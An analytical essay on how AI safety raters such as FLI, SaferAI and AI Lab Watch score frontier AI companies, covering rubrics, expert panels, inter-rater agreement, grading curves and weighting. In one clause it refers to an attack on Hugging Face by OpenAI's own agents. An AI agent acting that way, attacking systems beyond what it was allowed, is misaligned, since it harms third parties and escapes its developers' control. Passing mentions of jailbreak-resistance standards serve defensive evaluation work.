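The largest gap is the absence of any published safety framework. Stelling and colleagues rate only companies that have published one, so eight companies named in a footnote get no score. Six of them, including Mistral and Z.ai (listed as Zhipu AI), had promised a framework at the Seoul summit but hadn't published it. The other two, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had neither made that promise nor published a framework.

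Leaving out companies that haven't published a framework makes sense for a study of what frameworks contain, but it means a company with a very weak framework would look better if it had never published one. Cohere kept its promise to publish and came last with 8%, while Mistral broke the same promise and doesn't appear in the table.

If SaferAI had scored the six companies that broke their promise at 0%, the median would have dropped from 18% to 13.5%. Adding Alibaba and DeepSeek, also at 0%, would have lowered it to 10.5%. SaferAI could keep its current averages and list these companies below Cohere, marked "no framework", with a note on whether they had promised one.

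FLI grades every company in every domain, so it can't skip any of them. For safety frameworks, it gave DeepSeek and Mistral an F, and Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai a D-. All four had signed general safety commitments, which earned them a little credit. The reviewers also slightly raised the grades of Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai for having dedicated safety teams.

That raise is hard to reconcile with a domain that is supposed to cover published frameworks, since a safety team is good to have but isn't a framework. xAI, which has published a framework, got a D, while the two companies without a published framework got a D-, a difference of 0.05 points in the composite. FLI's reviewers may have judged xAI's framework nearly worthless, but a company deciding whether to publish its first framework would see little reward for doing so.

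### Paying twice for the same silence

FLI has one indicator for how openly a company publishes its whistleblowing policy and another for how good the policy is. A company that keeps its policy private does badly on openness. If FLI knows nothing about the policy's contents, the company also gets zeros on quality.

Suppose a company has a policy that deserves a B (3.0) for quality and would earn an A (4.0) for transparency if published in full. If reviewers weighted the four governance indicators equally, keeping the policy secret would lower the company's governance score by a full point for transparency and another 0.75 for quality. Its composite score would fall by 0.29, compared with 0.17 if it lost points only for transparency. Reviewers may then mark the company down in the information sharing domain for keeping other things secret.

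Google mostly avoided the second penalty by describing its whistleblowing policy to FLI, though the policy isn't public. It scored almost as well as Anthropic for quality. FLI had no such details from Z.ai, which scored 0 on every item. Not publishing the policy still lowered Google's quality score a little, because one item is whether everyone the policy covers can easily read it, and Google got a 2 on that item.

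Some double counting is defensible. A private whistleblowing policy is worse than a public one with the same wording, because outsiders can't point out its flaws and job applicants can't read it before they join. A company with no policy deserves to lose both sets of points. But double counting may give secrecy more weight than the rater intended. FLI set aside a sixth of the composite for information sharing, yet a company's silence can lower its grade in all six domains.

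One remedy is to leave gaps out of the practice score and penalize them only under transparency. In the earlier example, A would have 60% for practice and 40% for transparency, since it disclosed four criteria of ten, while B would have 50% and 100%. If transparency has a weight of $w$, B comes out ahead when:

$$50(1 - w) + 100w > 60(1 - w) + 40w$$

This holds when $w$ is greater than 1/7, so a weight of 1/6 would be enough to put the more open company first. But it wouldn't be enough to give A a reason to disclose more. If A revealed a fifth practice worth 30%, its practice score would fall from 60% to 54% and its transparency score would rise from 40% to 50%. With a weight of 1/6, its overall score would fall by about 3.3 points, so A would score higher by not revealing the practice.

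It seems better to keep the zeros for undisclosed criteria in the practice score and take transparency out of the total. The rater would publish A's result as 24%, with four of ten criteria disclosed, and B's as 50%, with all ten disclosed. Silence would then lower A's score only once, and A could raise its score by disclosing any practice that would earn more than zero.

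## Expert panels and fixed criteria

Raters differ in how they turn evidence into scores. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asks outside experts for one overall judgment of each company in each domain. SaferAI uses a formula to combine hundreds of smaller judgments. Both methods rely on human judgment, but FLI's reviewers have much more freedom to decide what matters.

### FLI's panel

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) first sort the evidence into a grading sheet for each of the six domains. For every indicator, they explain what it covers and why FLI included it, then list the facts about each company, highlighting anything that comes from the survey. They also summarize the relevant Chinese rules and list related European and American laws, but FLI tells reviewers to treat these as background and not as a rubric (written criteria for each score).

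On June 3, 2026, FLI sent the sheets to seven reviewers. It had assigned them domains that matched their expertise, so not every reviewer graded every domain. Reviewers gave each company one letter grade per domain, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and could add a short justification and recommendations. FLI averaged these grades to get each domain grade. It published the averages and some of the comments, but not the individual grades.

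FLI says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but that doesn't make them neutral. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk. Both know the subject well, but a panel of software executives would probably have graded more leniently. FLI acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments.

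The panel also changes over time. Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) lists seven graders for the first edition, only four of whom were still on the panel in 2026. A change in a company's grade between those editions may be partly due to the change in graders.

Because the individual grades are confidential, readers can't tell a consensus from a split. A C in one domain could mean that seven reviewers each gave a C, or that three gave a B, three gave a D and one gave a C, which has the same average. In the second case, the company's grade depends heavily on who was on the panel.

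### SaferAI's criteria

Stelling and colleagues wrote a short checklist for each of their 65 criteria. A researcher compares a company's framework with the checklist and picks one of seven levels.

| Score | What the framework contains |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the subject |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgment with almost no detail |
| 25% | Limited information and some sign of early planning |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
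| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard in every respect |

The levels are closer together at the ends of the scale because the researchers thought telling a missing commitment from a minimal one took more precision than separating two middling ones. They admit that the boundary between 25% and 50% isn't always clear, although crossing it doubles the score.

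One researcher scored the criteria for identifying, analyzing and treating risks, and a second scored those for governance. Two others then reviewed all the scores to check that the reasoning was sound and that the team had treated companies alike. When a company updated its framework during the project, the team rescored the affected criteria. The published explanations total more than 100,000 words.

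One criterion reads "Risk tolerance is at least qualitatively defined for all risks". A risk tolerance is the most risk a company is willing to accept. To meet this criterion, the company must state its tolerance clearly for each type of risk. It can give a figure, for example a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage, but describing a scenario is enough.

Amazon's framework scored 25% because it only implies a risk tolerance, by referring to capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks". OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It scored 50%, partly because it doesn't explicitly link that definition to its capability thresholds. Meta scored 75% for listing the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams.

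A reader could reasonably object that OpenAI gives numbers and Meta doesn't say what "widespread" means. Because the weights are public, the reader can also work out what the objection is worth. This criterion counts for a third of a group that makes up 80% of a larger group, which makes up 35% of one of the four dimensions. Raising OpenAI by one level, from 50% to 75%, would therefore change its overall score by:

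$$25 \times \frac{1}{3} \times 0.80 \times 0.35 \times 0.25 \approx 0.6 \text{ points}$$

OpenAI finished about one point behind Anthropic, so two or three successful objections of this size could change who came first.

Publishing every score also helps readers find mistakes. SaferAI's main results rank OpenAI first for risk analysis, with 28% to Meta's 27%, but an appendix ranks Meta first, with 30% to OpenAI's 25%. The difference comes from a group of criteria on how companies turn their risk tolerance into thresholds and safeguards. The main results are consistent with scores of 34% for OpenAI and 29% for Meta in that group, but the appendix gives OpenAI 29% and Meta 34%. OpenAI's four scores within the group are 33%, 32%, 25% and 25%, weighted 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, which average just under 30%. The appendix therefore seems to be right, and Meta should rank first for risk analysis.

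### A rubric with fewer questions

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a method between these two. The rubric has seven broad criteria, such as how robust a framework is, and 21 indicators that make the criteria more concrete. Graders give each criterion a letter from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). They apply the same criteria to every framework but have to decide for themselves what counts as meeting each one well.

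"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" suggests three ways to apply its rubric. In a survey, experts grade a company's framework separately and the organizer combines their answers, much as FLI does. In a Delphi study, experts grade anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then grade again, usually over several rounds. Someone who missed a passage can then correct their grade, so any disagreement that remains is probably a real difference of opinion. However, graders may also drift towards the majority without being persuaded. In an audit, graders can also look at evidence from inside the company.

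Stelling and colleagues say that the proposal stopped short of grading any companies. They also object that a term like "robustness" names a quality but not the practices that would achieve it. A company that wants to know what to fix could fairly make the same complaint. But a long list of practices can fail to capture the quality it is meant to measure, and a grader who considers robustness directly may notice that failure.

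### Unforeseen problems and repeatable scores

The best argument for an expert panel is that experts can notice problems that no indicator covers. One of FLI's reviewers complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't discuss how they choose which risks to test. Another criticized relying on interpretability (research into what happens inside a model) as the main safety strategy, because "detection is not prevention". A checklist that counted interpretability papers would have given the same companies higher scores for publishing more of them.

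Experts can also judge whether a plan is adequate, which SaferAI's criteria do not settle. For example, one reviewer called Anthropic's plan for limiting the risks of self-improving AI "sensible but entirely inadequate".

This freedom also lets reviewers' own theories influence the grades. Many researchers think interpretability is promising, and a panel of them might have given Anthropic a better grade for the same work. FLI's report doesn't show how many of its reviewers shared the objection or how much it lowered any company's grade.

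Another problem is the halo effect, in which a general impression of someone influences judgments on particular points. Cohere came last in SaferAI's ratings but scored 75%, the highest of the twelve companies, for how it decides which risks are most severe and likely. A reviewer giving Cohere one grade for its whole framework could easily have overlooked that strength.

Fixed criteria also reflect a theory. SaferAI's are based on the assumption that AI companies should manage risk roughly as airlines and nuclear plants do. Stelling and colleagues concede that AI may need methods that don't exist yet, and a company that invented one might get no credit for it under these criteria. But SaferAI's theory is at least public and applies to every company in the same way, so critics can see what they are disputing.

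### Experts against formulas

Psychologists have for decades studied a similar choice, between experts who weigh the facts of a case in their heads and formulas that combine the facts the same way every time. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies comparing the two on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

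Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that even a very crude formula can predict better than experts. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated only 0.19 with professors' later ratings of the same students (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Adding up test scores, college grades and the quality of the applicant's college, with equal weights, gave a correlation of 0.48. Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing what to look at and judging each item, but much worse at combining the items.

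Later reviews have mostly also found that formulas predict better than experts. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) covered 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%. The advantage was larger in hiring, where *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel et al., 2013) found that formulas predicted job performance over 50% better than experts did.

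These results count against one step in FLI's method. Its reviewers combine as many as ten indicators in their heads to reach a domain grade, a task Dawes thought experts do badly. SaferAI's researchers rate one item at a time and use a formula to combine the ratings.

However, the studies had a right answer to check against, such as whether a prisoner reoffended. Safety ratings have no equivalent, because whether a company has an accident depends partly on luck. Nobody can calculate how well FLI's or SaferAI's scores predict safety, so nobody can show that one method is more accurate than the other.

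Dawes's simple sum also worked because grades and test scores predict how students perform. A board committee on risk plausibly makes an AI company safer, but there have been too few accidents to test this. If a criterion is irrelevant, a formula that includes it will still count it every time.

Two other differences favor the panel. Many of the studies compared a formula with individual experts, while FLI averages the judgments of several, which cancels out some of their errors. Most of the studies also dealt with large numbers of similar cases. Meehl himself pointed out that a formula for predicting whether someone will go to the movies should be overruled if the person has just broken a leg. AI companies produce more exceptional events like this than most subjects do. One example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents.

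One advantage of a formula is that it always gives the same total for the same item scores. A reviewer grading the ninth company late at night may weigh the items differently than for the first. Consistency matters even if nobody knows the ideal grade, because companies with the same record should get the same grade.

FLI could combine expert panels with fixed criteria. Reviewers would score each indicator separately, a formula would produce the domain grade, and reviewers could overrule it if they gave a written reason. FLI would publish the grade before and after any override. Overrides should be rare, because experts tend to see too many exceptions, as Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989).

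The main drawback is the extra time reviewers would need. With 37 indicators and nine companies, a reviewer who graded everything would make 333 judgments instead of 54. If FLI assigned two reviewers to each indicator, the panel would make 666 judgments, or about 95 per reviewer, which seems manageable.

### Agreement between raters

Even without a right answer to compare scores with, raters can check whether different people reach the same score from the same evidence. Researchers call this inter-rater agreement. The simplest measure is the share of cases in which two people give the same score, but this share can be high by chance. If two people each fail 90% of companies at random, they will agree 82% of the time.

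A common statistic that corrects for this is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each person uses each score. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two reviewers each pass or fail the same ten companies. In the first case, each reviewer passes five companies, and in the second, each passes two. They agree on eight companies in both cases.

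| | Both pass | Both fail | Disagree | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each passes five | 4 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Each passes two | 1 | 7 | 2 | 80% | 68% | 0.38 |

The second case is closer to AI safety ratings, where low scores are common. On many of SaferAI's criteria, nearly every company scored 0% or 10%, so two researchers would often agree even if they read the frameworks carelessly. For letter grades, weighted kappa is better because it counts a B against a B- as a smaller disagreement than a B against an F.

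Neither FLI nor SaferAI publishes a measure of agreement between raters, though FLI's report describes some disagreements. AI Lab Watch had only one judge, so there were no scores to compare. Stelling and colleagues say that they "iterated until disagreements were minimal", but don't report how large the disagreements were at first. Agreement after discussion is weak evidence of a clear rubric, since colleagues can usually settle on a number. A better test would be to have two people score the same frameworks separately and publish their scores before discussing them.

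Two other projects did report how often their scorers initially agreed. For the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, in 2023, two researchers agreed on 85.2% of 1,000 yes-or-no scores. The average company earned 37% of the points, so if both researchers said yes about that often, kappa was about 0.7, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, the two scorers agreed 75.6% of the time. The average score was 53%, which gives a kappa of about 0.5 under the same assumption. Both projects used yes-or-no questions and written definitions, so a panel choosing among more than ten letter grades with its own weights would probably agree less often.

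High agreement wouldn't prove that a rating is right. Seven reviewers with similar training could share a blind spot, and a badly chosen criterion can be easy to score. Low agreement is more informative, because it shows that a company's result depends on who did the grading.

### What one reviewer can change

The published results show how little it takes for one reviewer to change a company's overall grade. Suppose all seven reviewers grade a domain, and one of them raises a company's grade by a full letter, or one point. The domain score rises by 1/7 of a point. The domain is one of six, so the composite score rises by:

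$$\frac{1}{7} \times \frac{1}{6} = \frac{1}{42} \approx 0.024$$

OpenAI scored 2.28, which was 0.02 short of a C+. It would have closed that gap if one reviewer had given it a B instead of a C in a single domain. Google DeepMind barely earned a C with 2.01, and a single grade one full letter lower would have reduced its score to 1.99, a C- under the stricter rounding rule.

The effect is larger in domains that fewer reviewers graded. With three reviewers, a full-letter change by one of them shifts the composite by 1/18, or about 0.056. FLI doesn't say how many reviewers graded each domain, so 0.024 is the smallest effect a full-letter change could have.

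A consistently strict reviewer affects scores more than a single unusual grade does. If one of seven reviewers were replaced by someone who graded every domain a full letter lower, every company whose grades could drop that far would lose 1/7 of a point, or about 0.14. The ranking of the companies would barely change, but several letter grades could.

SaferAI's method limits the effect of any single score but gives one person's scoring habits more influence. The researcher who first scored three of the four dimensions shaped 75% of every company's total. If that person scored every criterion in those dimensions 10 points too low and the two colleagues who checked the work didn't notice, each company would lose 7.5 points. Outsiders could detect this by rescoring a sample of the criteria from the published quotations.

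Nobody can check FLI's grades in this way, but FLI could show readers roughly how uncertain the grades are without naming any graders. For each company and domain, it could publish the number of graders and the lowest, median and highest grade. If OpenAI's grades in one domain ran from B+ to D, readers would know not to give much weight to a difference of 0.02 points.

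## Absolute standards and relative curves

A reviewer who gives a company a B+ is comparing it with either a fixed standard or the other companies. Under absolute grading, the reviewer sets the standard without regard to how the companies perform, so all of them could pass or all could fail. Under relative grading, or grading on a curve, a company's grade depends on how well the others did.

Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea grades large classes on a curve. According to *Development of strategies to improve the students' learning by participation in class* (2015), at most 35% of students can get an A or A+, and at most 65% can get a B or better. If FLI graded the nine companies it rates this way, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could each get an A, and Meta and Z.ai could each get a B. On FLI's actual scale, Z.ai got a D-, with 0.88 points out of 4.3. Alibaba Cloud scored 0.01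 points less than Z.ai and could get no better than a C on the curve.

Relative scales also exist for AI governance. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, describes an IQ-like score, with an average of 100 and a maximum of 200, that compares companies only with others in their industry. A score of 110 shows that a hospital is above average for health care, but not whether its governance is good.

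FLI, SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and the Transparency Index all grade on absolute scales. Readers need to know what a perfect score means to interpret their scores.

### Where the top of the scale comes from

SaferAI based its 100% mark on standards in aviation, nuclear power and finance. Stelling and colleagues call this an "aspirational benchmark" rather than a description of what AI companies can currently achieve. They set it that high because regulators and investors may expect AI companies to offer the same assurance as other dangerous industries. That expectation is reasonable, but airlines had decades of accidents to learn from. A reader can't tell from Anthropic's 34% whether the company is careless or merely belongs to a young industry.

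The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers a short description of each letter. The scale for existential safety, in slightly simplified wording, is:

| Grade | What the company has |
|---|---|
| A | A comprehensive strategy backed by evidence, with quantitative safeguards and research plans for keeping AI under control |
| B | A strong strategy, with technical methods likely to prevent catastrophe |
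| C | A basic strategy with few measurable safeguards |
| D | Vague or incomplete plans |
| F | No credible strategy; the company lacks safeguards or adds to catastrophic risk |

A top grade on this scale means doing what the danger seems to require. Nobody knows how to reliably control an AI more capable than people, so even a B may be out of reach for now. A strict reviewer could fail every company that builds frontier models, because building them arguably adds to catastrophic risk. The highest grade in this domain was a D+, and six of the nine companies got an F.

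FLI's scale for risk assessment is partly relative. An A requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations, which depends on what the best companies are doing. If testing improves across the industry, an A becomes harder to earn even though the wording stays the same. An A also requires "no serious harm potential", which describes the model more than the assessment. Under a literal reading, a company that tested a dangerous model perfectly could not earn an A.

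AI Lab Watch's standard was Stein-Perlman's own view of what companies should do. A company would score 100% if it did everything on his list. According to the site, the list isn't exhaustive and he endorses "the words more than the numbers", so a company with 100% could still be dangerous.

The reader who asked under Stein-Perlman's announcement what such scores meant had first called the percentages guesswork and suggested dropping them. Three months later, nobody had answered the question. habryka, who had helped design the site, told someone else that the numbers helped people decide where to look, usually where companies differed most or a score was unusually high or low. That is a good reason to publish scores for comparing companies, but it doesn't explain what 37% means. A paragraph describing an imaginary company that scored 50% would have helped.

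### The peer ceiling

SaferAI offers a second way to read its scores. For each criterion, Stelling and colleagues take the highest score that any of the twelve companies achieved, then combine these scores using the usual weights:

$$C = \sum_i w_i \max_j s_{ij}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is company $j$'s score on criterion $i$, and $w_i$ is that criterion's weight. They call the result the peer ceiling. If one company scored 80% and 20% on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 30% and 60%, their totals would be 50% and 45%, but the ceiling would be 70%, the average of the two best scores, 80% and 60%.

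The actual ceiling is 51%, which a company could reach by copying its competitors' best commitment on every subject. Dividing the published scores by this ceiling turns them into relative scores.

| Dimension | Peer ceiling | Median company | Median as share of ceiling | Top company as share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% | 34% | OpenAI, 68% |
| Risk analysis | 28% | 17% | 61% | OpenAI, 100% |
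| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% | 39% | Anthropic, 76% |
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% | 27% | Anthropic, 65% |
| Overall | 51% | 18% | 35% | Anthropic, 67% |

On a relative curve, Anthropic's score rises from 34% to 67%, although its framework is the same. The median company still has only about a third of what its competitors have shown to be possible. A commitment that a direct competitor has already made is harder for a company to dismiss as unfair than a comparison with nuclear power.

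The relative scores are most misleading for risk analysis. The typical company gets 61% of the ceiling in this area, its best result, but only because the ceiling is so low. No company has a good method for analyzing risk, so even a weak method comes close to the best available.

The ceiling for risk analysis also seems slightly too low. It equals OpenAI's score of 28%, which is possible only if OpenAI had the best score on practically every criterion in that dimension. But Meta beat OpenAI by 25 points on defining its risk tolerance. Giving OpenAI Meta's score on that criterion would add 2.3 points, so the ceiling must be at least about 30%. The correction raises the overall ceiling by only about 0.6 points.

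Dividing every total by 51% leaves the ranking unchanged, but dividing each dimension by its own ceiling before averaging changes it. OpenAI would then score 71% and Anthropic 68%, mainly because OpenAI would get full marks for risk analysis. OpenAI would still lead with a ceiling of 30%. A rater using the peer ceiling should therefore apply it only to the total, or explain why beating weak competitors in one dimension deserves so much credit.

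A peer ceiling also changes when the companies change their practices. Only Anthropic documents anything like an executive risk officer. If it deleted that role from its framework, the ceiling would fall and the relative scores of the other eleven companies would rise. Adding a company to the study can raise the ceiling but never lower it, so ceilings from studies of different sizes aren't comparable.

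No company has shown that it can make all the best commitments at once. Each commitment is evidently feasible for at least one company, but a small company like Cohere might struggle to afford what Anthropic or Google can. The 51% is best read as a rough target for the next few years.

### A floor built from competitors' defenses

FAR.AI, which runs the leaderboard that measures how hard models are to jailbreak, bases its minimum standard entirely on defenses that competing developers already use in their products. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, this Minimal Standard for Safeguards lists attacks that a frontier model should withstand. The first version covers a set of popular jailbreak techniques and systematic ways to combine them.

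A standard based on what competitors do is relative in its contents, but each model passes or fails on its own results. Every model could therefore pass, whereas not every model can get a top grade on a curve that reserves those grades for a fixed share.

A minimum standard suits this kind of risk because someone who wants help with a weapon can try several models and use whichever one helps. The public's safety therefore depends heavily on the model with the weakest safeguards. Even better defenses at Anthropic would do little to stop an attacker who can use Grok. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need the most testing.

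A developer that fails could have used a defense that a competitor already has, so failing is strong evidence of neglect. Passing proves much less, and FAR.AI's announcement presents the results this way, which is right for any minimum standard.

However, a standard built from existing practice can't require anything that nobody does yet. In SaferAI's study, no company scored above 10% on looking for previously unidentified kinds of risk. A minimum drawn from those twelve frameworks would require almost no such work, and all twelve companies could pass. Aviation's example shows what the whole AI industry is missing.

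### How grades affect effort

The choice of scale may also change how hard companies try. Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010), in *Grading exams*, modeled students who care mainly about class rank and found that broad letter grades often motivate them better than exact scores.

In FLI's results, Anthropic scored 2.66, a C+, and OpenAI scored 2.28, a C. If readers looked only at exact scores and Anthropic cared only about coming first, it could let its score fall by 0.37 and still lead. If readers looked only at letter grades, both companies would have a reason to make a small improvement. OpenAI would need only 0.02 more points to tie Anthropic at a C+, and Anthropic could then regain its lead by gaining 0.04 points, enough for a B-.

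Letter grades can also weaken the incentive to improve. Meta, at 1.32, would need another 0.38 points to move from a D+ to a C-, so a modest improvement would not change its grade. FLI publishes the overall scores next to the letters, which probably reduces both effects.

When students differ greatly in ability, the model implies that teachers should give fewer A's than there are top students, so that even the best have to compete for one. An absolute scale can have the same effect if its top grade is hard but possible to reach. FLI's panel has given no developer an overall grade above C+ in the last two editions, so an A is unlikely to motivate any of them, and the next letter up matters more.

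*Grading exams* also proves that absolute grading works better than a curve if students' scores are independent. AI companies' scores often aren't independent. For example, when the Transparency Index made several questions harder, they became harder for every company. A curve would have cancelled out that change, just as it protects students from an unusually difficult exam. The proof is therefore only modest support for absolute grading of AI companies.

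Stelling and colleagues found that several of these companies measure their own risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. This is a stronger argument for absolute grades, because a curve would do nothing to discourage such a decline. If all nine companies cut their safety testing by the same amount, their ranks and curved grades would stay the same, while FLI's absolute grades should fall.

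Grading on a curve also always produces a leader, even when the whole industry's safety practice is poor, and that company can advertise its rank. One of FLI's reviewers complained that companies were already "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences on the largest risks were marginal.

The main weakness of absolute grading is that it can give all developers similarly low grades. Meta and Mistral both got an F for existential safety, although reviewers said that Meta had begun to engage with the subject and that Mistral tended to dismiss it. FLI could fix this by publishing the numerical score behind each domain grade, as it does for the overall grade.

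On balance, absolute grading is better because readers can't tell from a ranking alone whether the best company is good enough. With absolute grades, they can still rank the companies by score.

The case for coarse grades is different when companies can refuse to take part. Certifiers often publish only "pass" even when they have measured quality more precisely. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) show in *Coarse Grades* that this can leave the public better informed, because companies of middling quality become more willing to apply. A company that expects to score 45 out of 100 may stay away if the certifier will publish its score, but apply if everyone above 40 gets the same certificate.

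This matters little for the grades themselves at FLI or SaferAI, which rate companies with or without their consent. It matters more for voluntary audits, and perhaps for the Transparency Index, which publishes exact scores and has had trouble getting companies to submit reports.

### Whether the standard should rise

An absolute standard can stay the same for years while the models become much more dangerous. In an invented example, people try 1,000 times a year to misuse a model for an attack, the safeguards stop 99.9% of attempts, and each attempt that gets through has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The expected number of disasters a year is:

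$$1{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.01$$

If a more capable model raises the chance of disaster from 1% to 10% per successful attempt, the same safeguards allow ten times as many expected disasters. To bring the expected number back to 0.01, the company would have to stop 99.99% of attempts instead of 99.9%. A rater who gives full marks for stopping 99.9% would give the old and new models the same score.

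FLI accepts this reasoning for existential safety, where its instructions say that a company's strategy should scale with its ambitions and timelines. FAR.AI plans to keep raising its minimum as attacks and defenses improve. Stelling and colleagues keep their method fixed so that outsiders can follow each company's progress. This is an advantage because, if a rater raises the standard every year, a company's score can fall while its practice improves.

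The 2025 Transparency Index had harder questions, but its low average is hard to blame on an impossible standard, because IBM scored 95. According to Stanford CRFM, that was the highest score in any of the three editions and ten points above the best of 2024.

A rater can avoid part of the problem by holding the acceptable risk constant instead of the required safeguards. In the example, the standard would be 0.01 expected disasters a year for every model, so a more capable model would need better protection. SaferAI's criteria already partly follow this approach, because they reward companies for stating how much risk they will accept and linking their safeguards to it. Such a standard is hard to apply because nobody can estimate the chance of an AI disaster to within a factor of ten.

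Until somebody can, raters will need to keep and update lists of safeguards. They should announce each change in advance and, as with new indicators, score companies with and without it in the first year.

### Where one letter ends and the next begins

Even with a fixed standard, a rater who uses letter grades has to decide how to treat scores that fall between them. FLI assigns 4.0 to an A, 3.7 to an A-, 3.3 to a B+ and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. It appears to round scores down in its 2026 table. Rounding to the nearest letter would change six of the nine overall grades.

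| Company | Score | Letter in FLI's table | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Two of FLI's main findings depend on how it converts scores to letter grades. FLI stresses that no company scored above a C+ and that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. If FLI rounded to the nearest letter, Anthropic would have a B- and only Mistral would fail. Confusion among FLI's staff about the rule might also explain why the report's text and table give OpenAI different grades.

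The domain grades seem to follow the same rule. Z.ai got three F's, a D-, a D and a C-. If FLI had rounded to the nearest letter, the highest possible scores would be just under 0.35 for each F, 0.85 for the D-, 1.15 for the D and 1.85 for the C-. These maximums average 0.82, but Z.ai's overall score is 0.88, so at least one of its domain scores must have been closer to the next letter up than to the grade it got.

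Rounding down fits FLI's description of its letter values as "grade boundaries", since a university that sets the boundary for a C+ at 2.3 normally requires at least 2.3. But FLI also uses these values to convert each reviewer's letter into a number, so one stricter reviewer can lower a company's grade even where an equally generous one couldn't raise it. If six reviewers give a company a C+ and the seventh gives a C, the average is 2.26 and the company gets a C. If the seventh gives a B- instead, the average is 2.36 and the company stays at C+.

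Rounding to the nearest letter grade would represent the panel's opinion better. Reviewers of a company that scores 2.28 rated its record, on average, almost exactly a C+.

The F covers everything from 0 up to 0.7, about twice the range of any other letter in the table. Mistral and xAI both failed, although xAI's score was almost double Mistral's. Teachers also have to choose how much of the scale to give to failure. *Relative impacts of different grade-scales on student success in introductory physics* (2019) describes two scales from a course at the University of California, Davis. The other grades were equally wide on both, but on one scale an F covered everything from 0 to 6, so a single terrible answer could lower a student's average much more.

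FLI's F is mild by comparison, only 0.7 points below a D-. An F instead of a D- in one domain lowers a company's overall score by about 0.12 points. FLI could make a complete failure in one domain count for more by widening the gap between the two grades, but it would then have to recalculate its earlier editions to keep the trend comparable.

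## Combining risk areas into one score

A rater that has graded a company in several areas can leave the grades separate or combine them into a composite score. To combine them, it has to decide how much each area counts and whether a good result in one can make up for a bad result in another.

### The weights raters use

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) weights its six domains equally and lets each reviewer decide how to weight the indicators within each domain. If a reviewer weighted those indicators equally, each of the four governance indicators would count for 4.2% of the overall score (1/24), and each of the ten information sharing indicators for 1.7% (1/60). Three of the four governance indicators are about whistleblowing, so that topic would make up 12.5% of the score, compared with 5.6% for the two indicators on a company's own tests for dangerous capabilities. Few people would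 choose these proportions on purpose; they result from how FLI sorted its indicators into domains.

SaferAI fixes the weights at every level. Stelling and colleagues divide each dimension's quarter of the total like this:

| Dimension (25% each) | Weights inside the dimension |
|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks 40%, unknown risks 20%, modeling how risks lead to harm 40% |
| Risk analysis | Setting a risk tolerance 35%, turning it into thresholds 65% |
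| Risk treatment | Safeguards 50%, monitoring 50% |
| Risk governance | Decision-making 25%, advice and challenge 20%, audit 20%, oversight 20%, culture 10%, transparency 5% |

Multiplying the weights at each level gives the weight of a single criterion. A policy of halting development when safeguards are inadequate is worth 20% of the thresholds group, so it counts for 0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 3.25% of the total. Explaining why the framework leaves out certain risks counts for 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 5%. It is hard to see why the explanation should matter more than the halting policy. SaferAI says its weights reflect each criterion's importance for managing risk, but this difference arises partly because only nine criteria share the 25% for risk identification, while fifteen share the 25% for risk analysis. A promise not to interfere with evaluators' findings counts for less than 0.2%, so scoring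 zero on it, as all twelve companies did, barely lowered their totals.

For some criteria, SaferAI uses the higher of two alternative scores. A company's score for the safeguards on a released model is normally a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on defining the safeguards precisely and 40% on showing that they work. A company that scored 50% and 25% on those two criteria would get 40%. If it also scored 75% for having outsiders verify the safeguards, the 75% would replace the 40%. So far no company has gained from this rule for released models, because none scored above 25% on outside verification.

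AI Lab Watch set its category weights by hand, giving 21% to preventing scheming, for example, but only 8% to sharing information on risks.

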